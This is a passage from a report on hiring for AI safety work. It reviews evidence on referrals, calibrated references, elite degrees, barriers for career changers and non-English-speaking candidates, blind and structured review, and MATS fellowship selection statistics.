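Unlike in normal hiring, the people making recommendations in this study were still applying for the job, so they might have avoided naming a strong competitor. The researchers made the competition more obvious to some of them by saying that only the top half would qualify. They saw no sign that this made recommendations worse, but the estimates were imprecise.

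The people someone recommends can be a poor sample of the good candidates they know, though an AI safety employer can't assume that its own staff would leave women out at the same rate as in Malawi. The way an employer asks can change who gets recommended. In Malawi, asking directly for a woman produced qualified women at little extra cost. An AI safety organisation could similarly ask its researchers for the best person they know who has never worked in the field.

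### Referees whom the reader can compare

The closest thing to a test of calibrated references comes from economics. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to one leading American PhD programme between 2013 and 2019. At least three referees per applicant each wrote a letter and rated the applicant on four qualities. More than half the ratings put the applicant in the top 5% of the referee's comparison group, and referees often disagreed about the same person.

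About 31% of referees wrote more than one letter to the programme during those years, and they supplied 63% of the letters. A committee could compare what such a referee said about different people. Repeat referees also distinguished more between applicants. On average, they rated an applicant about 2.2 points higher when the applicant's test score was 10 percentile points higher, compared with 1.6 points for one-time referees. The difference is modest, and test scores explained only about 4% of the variation in either group's ratings.

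Admissions committees seem to have given repeat referees much more weight. Among applicants with similar test scores, ratings and letters, those with three repeat referees had more than four times the odds of reaching a top-ten programme as those with none. This may partly reflect strengths missing from the data, because better students can more easily get letters from repeat referees. Repeat referees were also more famous. About 54% of those who wrote at least five letters were among the top 10% of economists in a widely used ranking, compared with 12% of those who wrote one. Committees could have been responding to a referee's fame rather than to their understanding of the referee's standards.

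Bai and colleagues also followed 2,456 applicants to see who became an assistant professor at a top-ten department five or six years later. They combined ratings and features of the letters into one score. Among applicants from similarly ranked PhD programmes, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 40% higher odds of getting such a job. Test scores no longer made a clear difference. So the referees knew something about applicants that the tests missed and that still mattered years later.

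This study is the best evidence for references in research hiring, because the applicants wanted to be researchers and the referees had often taught or supervised them. But only 52 people got these top jobs, and a post at a famous department is partly another judgement by people with similar tastes. The study doesn't measure the quality of anyone's research. Applicants also had at least three referees each, so a committee could weigh one enthusiastic reference against the others. An employer who phones one trusted contact can't do this.

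### Ability and access in elite degrees

In the same economics data, about 44% of applicants from the 12 American "Ivy-Plus" universities (the Ivy League plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago) reached a top-ten PhD programme, compared with roughly 18% of other applicants. Ivy-Plus graduates also had about twice the odds of becoming a professor at a top-ten department, even when compared with applicants who had similar scores and similar types of referee.

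An admissions committee that favoured them was therefore choosing people who tended to succeed. They may have succeeded because Ivy-Plus universities admit more able students, in which case the degree is a useful sign of ability. Or the degree may bring opportunities, so that its holder does better than an equally able person without it. Bai and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

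Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, measured how much difference attending a selective university makes. They linked admissions records from several such universities to test scores and tax returns, then compared applicants who got in from the waiting list with those who didn't. This comparison works only if the people who got in were no abler than the others. To check this, they looked at how other Ivy-Plus universities had judged the same applicants, and found that both groups had done equally well there. Admission from the waiting list seemed to depend on things like whether the university orchestra needed a particular instrument.

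Attending an Ivy-Plus university instead of a leading public one raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by about 60%. It nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and tripled the chance of working for a prestigious firm, but made little difference to average earnings. This looks more like better access to a few sought-after jobs and graduate schools than a large gain in every student's ability, which should have raised average earnings too. However, elite universities might also teach something that matters only in top jobs.

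Part of the result about prestigious firms is nearly circular, because Chetty and colleagues define such firms as those that employ an unusually large share of Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally well. The list overlaps closely with outside rankings of hospitals, research institutions and other non-profits, but it still partly measures where Ivy-Plus graduates tend to work.

The degree does give some information about ability. Among Ivy-Plus applicants, admissions test scores and the universities' ratings of academic strength predicted later success well. Being a former student's child, being a recruited athlete or having impressive extracurricular activities did not predict it beyond the advantage of attending a better university. These three factors were also the main reasons why applicants from the richest 1% of families were 58% more likely to get in than middle-class applicants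 with the same test scores. An employer who sees only the name of the university can't tell whether a graduate got in through academic strength or one of these other factors.

Earnings and prestigious jobs are poor measures of research, so these results don't show how well an elite degree predicts someone's work on AI safety. They do show that counting credentials separately can lead employers to overestimate a candidate's ability. If one of two equally able people gets into Harvard from the waiting list, that person is more likely to go on to an elite graduate school and then a prestigious employer. A hiring manager may count all three as independent signs of ability, when the second and third are partly results of the first.

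## How career changers and candidates outside the English-speaking hubs fare

People who have built a career in another field or country often have degrees, past employers and referees that AI safety organisations don't recognise. Most of the evidence on how they fare comes from interviews and personal accounts. These describe the obstacles in detail, but nobody seems to have counted how many of them apply and how many are hired.

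### Experienced professionals trying to get in

The fullest account is the 2026 study that reported 670 applications for a single post. It draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to join the field, and with seven people who lead organisations in it or match candidates to jobs. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience, in areas such as government, law, healthcare and technology. Thirteen people described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had ever made.

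At least three of the applicants had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring programmes. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, but the final interviewer hadn't seen the work.

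Seven of the 18 reached a point where continuing no longer seemed sustainable. Five had started something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were considering it. Three had won a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship.

Seven out of 18 shouldn't be read as the share of career changers who give up. Most of the professionals came forward after the authors' first article, which described entry to the field as unreliable and asked for people's stories. People who had entered the field easily had less reason to reply. The authors didn't separate people who had succeeded from those still trying, so the interviews can't be used to calculate a success rate. They also had a stake in finding a problem, since they had said from the start that the project would end in an intervention.

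Similar complaints go back several years. For *Thank You For Your Time*, Michaels (2024) surveyed 91 people looking for jobs linked to effective altruism in August and September 2023, and interviewed 19 of them. Of the 84 who said how they felt about the search, 75 (89%) mentioned negative feelings such as stress or hopelessness. Interviewees complained about a lack of feedback, hidden criteria and a preference for elite Western graduates. Survey respondents mentioned immigration problems and perceived discrimination against people from certain countries 11 times.

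Several interviewees said they got more interviews after they started networking instead of sending applications. That fits the critics' picture of the field, though they may also have become stronger candidates in the meantime. The survey covered all effective altruist causes, and nearly half the respondents had less than ten years' experience, so it can't serve as a baseline for the 2026 study. Michaels didn't collect nationality or other demographic data, and later called that a mistake.

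### Experience that employers can't read

People on the hiring side of the 2026 study confirmed some of what candidates said. Besides the five who said that values questions really tested familiarity with the community, three organisations reported trouble judging credentials from outside that community. Nine candidates didn't know which signals employers wanted.

One candidate with ten years in product development was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. The candidate also pointed out that people with that much initiative might not want to be employees. Someone with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people in AI safety that former government staff were too rigid and rule-bound. That person replied that public health staff constantly have to make decisions about new problems with too little information.

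Employers may also lack the expertise to judge candidates for jobs outside research, such as operations and communications. Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning how to do this, some of whom relied heavily on questions written by AI. In one case, the employer's work test measured different skills from those in the job description.

Employers have some reason to distrust impressive CVs from outside the field. One organisation found that people with strong operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate whose background looked less suitable did very well. The trials revealed both weaknesses and strengths that the CVs hadn't shown, which is a good argument for testing more career changers before rejecting them.

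Candidates are unlikely to tell employers much of this. One interviewee held back criticism of an organisation because it was also one of their references and was in close contact with other places they might apply to. In a field with many separate employers, that candidate could have spoken freely after being rejected.

It is also unclear how much employers want experienced outsiders. The first article drew on interviews with senior staff at AI safety organisations, mostly in governance or field-building. Several said the field was short of senior people with outside experience, and that such people could learn enough context for most non-research jobs in a few weeks. A reader who runs a career bootcamp was surprised, because the bootcamp attracted relatively large numbers of these people, and asked for an introduction to the employers who couldn't find them.

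Another reader, who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand, doubted that a few weeks would be enough without much individual mentoring. An accountant might be happy to stay one, but an operations manager who does well will expect promotion to a job that involves strategy. The employer then has to limit that person's prospects or promote someone who may not understand the disagreements behind the strategy. Other organisations might also hire the person for a job they don't suit.

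This worry about future leaders is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to require new hires to know the strategy already. An employee has a year or two to learn it before the first promotion, and the employer can watch their progress.

### The cost of trying

The interview study estimates how much time candidates collectively spend applying for one job. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, that is 2,000 hours, and all but four of them go to unsuccessful applications. Even if 90% of the applications are AI-generated and took almost no effort, the rest still take 200 hours, more than a month of full-time work. These estimates don't include later hiring stages. Five interviewees said that applications took much longer than employers had estimated.

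In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes putting paid work second for about six months. The unpaid work included redesigning an events page for one AI safety organisation and a whole website for another. Careers advisers and people at a conference in London said the field needed these skills. By June 2026, Marais had some promising leads but no paid contract.

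One commenter replied that if the field really had a huge demand for generalists, they wouldn't have to work for months without pay to get a job. The commenter thought people should at least say that the field needs *highly skilled* generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire some, asked how an advert could say this. He wrote that "apply if you can do X" mostly measures confidence, while "apply if you have done X" excludes people who could do it but haven't yet. He could ask trusted contacts for names, but then he wouldn't hire anyone from outside his circle.

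West also shared Marais's doubts about the common advice to write publicly. He would rather see candidates succeed at the work they want to do, which for most jobs isn't writing. Another commenter, Mark Aiken, suggested that organisations offer outsiders short contracts, for example to streamline recruitment or develop a communications strategy. Employers say the evidence they value most is having worked with a candidate, and these contracts would provide it while paying the candidate.

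One interviewee in the 2026 study pointed to a larger version of this idea, the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment of writing, analysis and communication. Every federal agency recognised the result, and those who passed had two paid years to see whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, but a group of organisations could agree to accept one another's test results.

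People who can keep applying seem to do better. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 people who had applied to an earlier cohort, compared with 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers. MATS attributes most of the gap to the early stages of selection, but its figures suggest mentors' choices mattered at least as much. In the empirical track, about 49% of returning applicants and 31% of first-timers reached the last stage, a ratio of 1.6. Of those who reached it, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.8, although the two groups had similar average composite scores (2.51 and 2.44).

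People who came close the first time are probably more likely to reapply, and many will have gained research experience since, so reapplying may not itself explain their success. Someone who needs a salary now may be unable to spend another year preparing, however promising their first attempt was.

### Barriers that reinforce each other

Career changers from outside the English-speaking world face further barriers. An editor with 15 years' experience in Russian-language media, who now lives in the United States, has argued that most ways into AI safety suit someone young, academic, fluent in English and free to move. In the editor's view, a mid-career foreigner may lack savings, recognised credentials, contacts and familiarity with the field's way of arguing all at once, so a programme that removes one of these barriers won't help someone whom the others still stop.

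The number of people who can enter the field depends heavily on whether the same people face all the barriers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people want to enter, and each needs savings, experience that employers recognise and a contact. Of these people, 300 have the savings, 300 have the experience and 300 have a contact.

| Who has what | Have all three | Could get in if a grant replaced savings |
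| --- | --- | --- |
| Having one says nothing about having the others | 27 | 90 |
| The same 300 people have all three | 300 | 300 |

In the first case, the grant more than triples the number who can get in, though 910 still can't. In the second, it helps nobody, because everyone who lacks savings also lacks the other two. The editor assumes something closer to the second case. The truth is probably in between, and a fellowship could find out by asking the people who decline its offers or drop out which problems they had.

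The editor thinks individuals can address some of these barriers. A person with an unfamiliar degree can publish work for employers to judge directly. The editor has built public test sets and software tools for evaluating AI systems. The editor also suggests that a translator might adapt a safety resource into another language and explain which concepts don't carry over.

Contacts are much harder to get alone. A livestream of a conference in London lets someone in another country watch the talks, but not meet people. Attending in person takes a ticket, a flight, perhaps a visa and several days off work, and the cost may be very high compared with local wages. Some conferences offer travel grants, but these are limited, and the editor thinks students find them easier to use than people with jobs and families do.

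This is one person's account, as the editor acknowledges, and parts of it may be too pessimistic. Most of the applicants that MATS streams ranked in summer 2026 had no referee from an AI safety organisation. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also found that only 80 of 647 fellowship alumni (12.4%) had done another AI safety fellowship first. That suggests these programmes mostly accept people who haven't done one before, although the data come from LinkedIn, where people may not list smaller programmes. However, an Oxford student could also be a first-time fellow, and would have none of the problems that the editor describes.

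### Visas and location

Visa rules are the clearest barrier because fellowships publish them. MATS accepts all nationalities and pays for travel and housing. For its winter 2027 programme, it provides J-1 exchange visitor visas to foreign fellows in Berkeley. It suggests London to people who have trouble getting an American visa but offers no visa support there, so this alternative works best for people who already have the right to live in Britain.

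The Anthropic Fellows Program required fellows in the cohorts that started in May and July 2026 to be in the United States, Britain or Canada and have permission to work there. Anthropic didn't sponsor visas for them, though it does for full-time staff in some cases, depending on the role and candidate. Over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, so people who couldn't get work permission on their own missed one of the best ways to show the company what they could do. They could still apply for a job directly, but without four months of work that an Anthropic mentor could vouch for.

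The Astra fellowship has broader visa support. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the programme supports J-1 visas and also takes foreign students who can get work permission through their American university. But it asks for at least two references and encourages applicants to include one from Constellation's network if they can, which might influence a mentor choosing between two applicants.

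| Fellowship | Help with visas | Remote work | Part-time work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, winter 2027 | J-1 for Berkeley, none for London | Case by case, depending mainly on the mentor | In exceptional cases, but not in the US on a J-1 |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | None | Only within the US, Britain or Canada | No |
| Astra, run by Constellation, September 2026 | J-1, and work permission for students at American universities | In rare cases | No |

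The MATS rule on part-time work shows how one barrier can make another worse. An exceptionally strong American applicant with other major commitments may be able to do the programme in Berkeley for 20 hours a week. A Brazilian with the same commitments who needs a J-1 visa can't, and would have to find a mentor willing to work remotely or get permission to be in Britain.

Nationality also mattered under MATS's older visa rules. In the call for an earlier cohort, MATS told applicants from countries in the American visa-waiver scheme that they could get approval in three days. Others needed a B-1 visa, which could take much longer depending on where they came from.

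Remote programmes avoid most of these problems. OpenAI's safety fellows can work remotely or at desks in Berkeley alongside other fellows, though the programme requires reference contacts. A remote fellow can get a mentor's reference without travelling abroad, but will meet fewer people who might hire them.

### Missing figures on nationality

MATS says that roughly half of its fellows are international. This shows that people from abroad can get in, but not whether their chances are as good as Americans'. The acceptance rates are equal if half the applicants are also international, but if 70% are, international applicants get in at less than half the American rate. "International" also covers both a Canadian at an English-speaking university and a Sudanese engineer.

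MATS's published analyses of its applicants don't show how candidates outside the English-speaking hubs fare. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers gender and race, and *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers education and whether applicants were students. Neither covers nationality, location or first language. No AI safety employer or fellowship seems to publish acceptance rates by region.

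Programmes could also record how many applicants they lose for practical reasons. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts rejected applicants into groups, such as those who need more training and those who applied for the wrong kind of research. It mentions people who couldn't get a visa, were in the wrong place or couldn't afford to come, but leaves them out of the main groups. Counting them separately would be easy and would show whether visa support or travel funding would bring in more able fellows.

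### Judgements of people who write in a second language

People in AI safety like writers to state their assumptions, say how confident they are in each claim and show their reasoning. The Russian-language editor agrees that these habits are valuable, but says that writers in some intellectual traditions show authority by drawing a subject together rather than by hedging visibly. A reviewer may then mistake a different convention for bad reasoning. Unusual phrasing in a second language could have the same effect.

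No published experiment seems to have tested whether reviewers in AI safety hiring penalise applicants for their English, though one would be fairly easy to run. A fellowship could take applications from people who learned English later in life, have an editor correct the language without changing the ideas, and randomly give reviewers the original or the corrected version. If the corrected versions scored higher, reviewers would be penalising the English. MATS already uses a language model to score applications against rubrics, so it could run both versions through the model in an afternoon.

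Testing style is harder, because adding explicit assumptions and confidence levels can change the argument. A reviewer may also be right to care about style if the research job requires people to write this way. The reviewer would then need to know how quickly a good researcher could learn the convention, and can't tell that from one application.

AI tools can help people write in a second language, but using them in applications is risky. The editor used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help translate the essay on barriers, then reviewed and revised the arguments. MATS forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a form or test explicitly allows it, and it monitors for AI use, so an applicant who did the same could be disqualified. In its analysis of the summer 2026 selection, MATS noted that applicants whose writing looked AI-generated were already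 at an implicit disadvantage, and that a clearer policy would be fairer.

Employers have good reason to restrict the use of AI in written applications, because they can now learn little about an applicant from a polished letter. But these rules make no distinction between applicants who use AI to translate their own ideas and those who use it to come up with ideas. A programme could let applicants submit an original in their own language alongside a translation, or rely more on tests that need little writing.

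Paid work tests may suit some of these candidates better than essays. NatKiilu (2024), a young African woman living in Africa, had been involved with effective altruism since 2021 when she wrote *Reflections on some experiences in EA*. She enjoyed work tests and praised organisations that paid for them, but struggled with questions such as why she wanted a job or what she was proud of, even though she knew the answers. This is one person's preference, and native English speakers can find such questions hard too, but a work test is closer to the job than an essay is.

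### Training outside the main hubs

Regional programmes can reduce travel costs and give people a first mentor. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the foundation supported a three-month research fellowship run by AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town. The ten fellows worked on topics such as the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. Their mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, so fellows could gain a referee whom employers in the main hubs might know.

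The Cape Town fellowship accepted about one applicant in 100, which implies roughly 1,000 applications for its ten places and makes it even more selective than MATS. It didn't reserve places for Africans, and its fellows included people from China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland as well as South Africa and Sudan. Cape Town may still be much easier for some Africans to reach.

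AI Safety Nigeria works at an earlier stage, bringing researchers, policymakers and practitioners together in groups to study alignment, failures of human oversight and catastrophic risk. One member, who leads AI safety work from Ibadan, said most participants had never come across these ideas and asked why nobody had brought them sooner. The same member also uses a role with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, to raise catastrophic risk in policy discussions.

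It is harder to say whether such programmes lead to jobs. The organiser in Ibadan describes participants' reactions but not their later careers, and ten fellows in Cape Town are too few to compare with MATS. The organiser thought that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands", mostly alongside other jobs and with almost no funding. A reader responded with a list of African research groups. The organiser hadn't heard of one of them, and agreed that more was going on than outsiders could see. If an organiser in Nigeria didn't know about the group, a hiring manager in London may not know how to judge experience there when it appears on a CV.

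Introductory training seems easier to get than a job or a research fellowship. For example, *First impressions of the EA AI safety ecosystem*, by a software professional in Bangalore with no research credentials, describes completing the Centre for Effective Altruism's career bootcamp in June 2026, about three months after first engaging with the movement. Courses like this can teach context to people anywhere, but they also increase the number of trained candidates competing for the same few posts.

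### When a foreign background helps

Some employers want people from outside the English-speaking world. In the 2025 survey of 38 AI safety leaders, Barnes found that respondents had trouble hiring people who spoke Mandarin and European citizens who knew the field. They also had trouble finding good chiefs of staff and people with policy experience. Respondents thought one to three years of relevant experience was often enough outside technical research, so a candidate with one of these backgrounds might not have to wait long to be hired.

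This is evidence that employers don't always prefer people from the usual British and American universities. Candidates whose nationality makes it harder to work in Berkeley can have an advantage elsewhere, probably because some European government posts require citizenship and because Chinese AI policy is much easier to understand for someone who reads Chinese. But employers want particular combinations of skills, which does little to help a Russian-speaking editor or a Nigerian engineer, and a European still needs to know the field.

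The survey also recorded the kinds of people leaders said they couldn't find, but not how leaders responded when such people applied. A manager may want a Mandarin speaker and still reject one whose CV lists no familiar organisations. Respondents advised candidates to publish their work and go to events, especially in Washington. A policy specialist in Beijing can publish from home, but would need a visa and an expensive flight to attend events in Washington.

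## Blind and structured review as remedies

Employers who want to rely less on contacts and credentials can make their reviews blind, structured or both. In a blind review, the reader judges an application without seeing the applicant's name, university, past employers or other identifying facts. A structured review leaves this information in but sets rules for how readers use it.

An employer can use blind review without structured review, or the reverse. A manager could read anonymous applications and pick the ones that feel right, or could see applicants' names and follow a detailed scoring guide that awards two points for a degree from Oxford. Blinding helps when readers react to facts they should ignore, while structure helps when they judge applicants by different criteria or become harsher by the fiftieth application.

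### Anonymous CVs in France

Blinding can harm the people it is supposed to help. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a programme in which the French public employment service anonymised CVs for hiring firms. Among firms that chose to take part, a random draw decided which received anonymous CVs and which received named ones. The firms with anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

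The firms chose to join, which partly explains the result. A firm that disliked minority candidates had little reason to volunteer, so the participants probably already treated these candidates relatively well. Hiding names mostly stops such firms from acting on that goodwill. A law requiring every firm to use anonymous CVs might have had a different effect.

Behaghel and colleagues also argue that employers take weak points in a CV less seriously when they know that the candidate belongs to a minority. For example, an employer might suspect that a candidate was unemployed for a year because other firms discriminated. An employer who can't see the candidate's name wouldn't know to make that allowance.

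Both explanations could apply to AI safety. The organisations most willing to try blind review are probably already worried about bias, so they may have the least prejudice to remove. And an applicant in Ibadan who has never worked in a machine-learning lab has had far fewer chances to do so than an applicant in Berkeley with the same CV. Reviewers can take that difference into account if they know where each applicant lives.

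This is a reason to be selective about what to hide. A programme could remove names and photographs, which readers rarely need, and still let applicants explain what opportunities they had.

### Prestige in peer review

The best experiments on hiding prestige come from academic publishing. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin ran one at a computer science conference on web search and data mining (*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, 2017). They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group.

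Reviewers who could see authors' names were more favourable to prestigious authors. The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, 1.58 times for papers from top universities and 2.10 times for papers from top companies. If a paper had a 30% chance of a positive review from someone who couldn't see who wrote it, the chance would rise to about 41% if the reviewer saw a famous author's name, and to about 47% if the reviewer saw a top company's name.

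Reviewers who saw names also volunteered for 22% fewer papers than those who didn't, and leaned towards papers from top institutions. Tomkins and colleagues therefore warn that papers weren't assigned at random. Someone who volunteers for a paper because they admire the author's earlier work may judge it more favourably than someone who liked the title.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a single paper, so differences between papers could not affect the reviews. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher, wrote it together and submitted it to a finance journal. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's and some saw no name.

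| Author shown to reviewers | Share recommending rejection |
| --- | --- |
| The Nobel laureate | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| The little-known researcher | 65% |

More of the invited researchers also agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name. The results suggest that anonymity helps an unknown author even without a famous name for comparison, because reviewers held Inoua's obscurity against the paper. But the study tested only one paper in one field, and another paper might have produced a smaller gap.

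Neither experiment shows that reviewers who saw the names made worse decisions. A busy reviewer who can't check every step of an argument may reasonably trust that a laureate got it right. Researchers need some later measure of quality to show that blinding improves selection.

*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the change. Papers rejected while reviewers could see names later got more citations than papers rejected after the change, which suggests that anonymous review was better at picking out weak papers. However, this compares different years, and other things about the conference may have changed too.

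Blinding doesn't help every kind of outsider. Tomkins and colleagues describe an older experiment by Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to named or anonymous review. Foreign authors, authors outside academia and authors from mid-tier institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were. This resembles the French result. Perhaps reviewers were making allowances for people with fewer advantages.

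### Anonymity in a small field

A reviewer can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified authors 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for those with at least 100 earlier publications. The American Economic Association gave up anonymous review in 2011, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain. However, *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), a study of programming-language conferences, found that anonymous review added minimal administrative work and strongly supported keeping it.

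Job applications in AI safety are harder to anonymise than conference papers. An applicant for a research job has to describe past projects, and only a handful of people may be working on a particular question. A mentor in the same area may recognise the applicant from having read the paper, seen the talk or supervised the co-author. Removing the paper's title would prevent this but would also remove the best evidence of what the applicant can do.

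Anonymous review also hides some applicants better than others, because mentors will recognise the work of people they already know. If the percentages from the finance paper carried over, mentors who saw names would reject 23% of insiders and 65% of strangers. If names were hidden but mentors still recognised the insiders' work, they would reject 23% of insiders and 48% of strangers. Imperfect blinding would therefore narrow the gap from 42 points to 25, but insiders would keep a large advantage.

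An employer can calibrate a reference only if they know who wrote it, so references can't usefully be blind. An organisation that wants both blind review and calibrated references would have to use them at different stages.

Work tests are the easiest part of an application to mark blind. Everyone answers the same new question, so the answers contain no famous project to recognise, and anonymising them only requires replacing each name with a number. Markers can record their scores before anyone opens the references. If a manager then prefers a candidate with a warm reference and a mediocre score over one with a better score and no reference, the organisation at least has a record of the choice and can check later how it turned out.

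### How much structure improves prediction

The main evidence for structured methods comes from ordinary jobs. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of studies that compared candidates' results on selection methods with their later job performance. Structured interviews predicted performance best, with an average correlation of 0.42. Work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, averaged 0.33.

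Unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting, did much worse. The estimate fell from the standard 1998 figure of 0.38 to 0.19.

The last column of the table shows what these correlations would mean for an employer who used only one method and hired the top 5% of candidates, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Method | Correlation with performance | Variation in performance explained | Performance of the average hire, compared with all candidates |
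| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 18% | Better than about 81% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 11% | Better than about 75% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 4% | Better than about 65% |

Even an unstructured interview beats choosing at random, but changing the questions and writing a scoring guide could roughly double that advantage. For a small organisation, this is probably the improvement that takes the least extra effort, since it already interviews candidates.

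Estimates vary widely around these averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% run from 0.18 to 0.66, so a badly designed one may be no better than a typical unstructured interview. Sackett and colleagues attribute some of this variation to differences between jobs and in how studies measured performance, and some to employers who take shortcuts. Combining methods also helps, with an average correlation of 0.47 across all combinations of up to five common methods.

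These estimates are lower than earlier ones mainly because earlier researchers overcorrected for range restriction. About 80% of the underlying studies tested current employees, whom employers had usually hired on other grounds, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Earlier researchers applied the same large correction to these studies as to studies of applicants, which made the methods look better than they were.

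Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can matter in studies of current staff too. Sackett and colleagues agreed, but only for cases where the method correlates above 0.7 with whatever the employer originally used and the employer took at most one applicant in ten. They think few of the studies met both conditions. If they are wrong, the true correlations are higher, but that alone wouldn't make unstructured interviews better than structured ones. AI safety employers often take far fewer than one applicant in ten, so an employer that tried a new test on its own staff could easily underestimate the test.

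Other limits matter more for this field. The performance figures are for jobs in general, and performance in research may be harder to predict. Work samples suit people who can already do the work, but many fellowships exist to teach it. There also seems to be no comparable figure for a calibrated reference, so it is unclear whether a good structured interview predicts performance better than a phone call to a trusted colleague.

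### How MATS's central score compared with mentors' choices

MATS's central scoring in summer 2026 is the most thoroughly documented attempt at structured review in AI safety. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares the composite score from that review with mentors' choices. Among the 791 empirical-track applicants who reached mentors, the AUC was 0.678 (95% confidence interval 0.631 to 0.724). This means that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by at least one stream had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked applicant about two-thirds of the time.

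Across all 1,683 empirical applicants the AUC was 0.823, but this figure is inflated because MATS used the score to decide which applicants reached mentors, and mentors couldn't rank the rest. Mentors may also have seen the score, which MATS describes as "informational" at that stage, so even the lower figure could partly reflect mentors following it.

Some applicants with low scores did reach mentors, because MATS advanced a few as special cases and others probably qualified through another track. The table shows how these applicants did, with MATS's percentages converted into numbers of people.

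| Composite score | Applicants | Reached mentors | Ranked | Share ranked among those who reached mentors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

MATS concludes that the bottom 60% of the pool had essentially no chance. That is true of the process as a whole, but mostly because 750 of those 1,010 people never reached a mentor. Streams ranked 22 of the 260 who did, or 8.5%.

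The 260 were probably stronger than their scores suggested, since something other than their scores got them through. But if the other 750 were even a quarter as likely to appeal to a mentor, the scoring stage kept out about 16 people whom some stream would have wanted. Such estimates of how many good candidates a filter misses are rare. The loss is modest compared with the 147 empirical applicants whom streams did rank, and reviewing 750 more applications would have been a lot of work.

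MATS now recommends making the score a firm cut-off, which would reject anyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of those who currently reach mentors. MATS's own *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* gives a reason for caution. Streams ranked 18.2% of people with a below-average composite score and at least two good results on other measures, such as a coding test and a test of research judgement, compared with 16.5% of people with an above-average composite and at most one other good result.

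The second group did at least as well, although MATS's commentary describes its chances as small. "Other results" also include how much AI safety experience an applicant listed, so some of these people may have been well-connected insiders with weak technical scores. A firm cut-off would also stop low scorers from reaching mentors, making it impossible to estimate what the filter misses unless a small random sample were still let through.

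### Testing research taste

MATS also set a test of research taste, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. The test was optional for each stream, and 393 of the 791 applicants took it.

MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the work test matched mentors' choices about as well as the composite score did among the same people, with AUCs of 0.634 and 0.624 respectively. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so each could add information to the other. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that using both raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669, though the confidence interval for the improvement (−0.005 to 0.095) just includes zero.

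This was the largest gain from any of the extra signals MATS tried, though MATS plays it down as no substantial improvement. A coding test added only 0.011. If the gain is real, the research-taste test is more useful than the size of the gain suggests, because research taste is what employers say they can't see on a CV. However, mentors probably saw the results, so the test may have influenced the choices it appeared to predict.

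| Grade on the research-taste test | Applicants | Share ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% |

The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI had an average score of 64.2, almost the same as the top grade's 64.4. The scores didn't separate very good applicants from those who misused AI, so MATS had to catch the latter some other way. Anyone it missed is presumably in one of the upper grades.

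A writing test for policy applicants was less informative, even though it had a fixed task and a scoring guide. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* describes the scores of ranked applicants as visibly higher, but its table gives ranked and unranked applicants the same mean (3.2) and median (3.5). Only 82 people took the test and 16 of them were ranked, so it could still have some value that these results don't show.

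### How far mentors departed from the score

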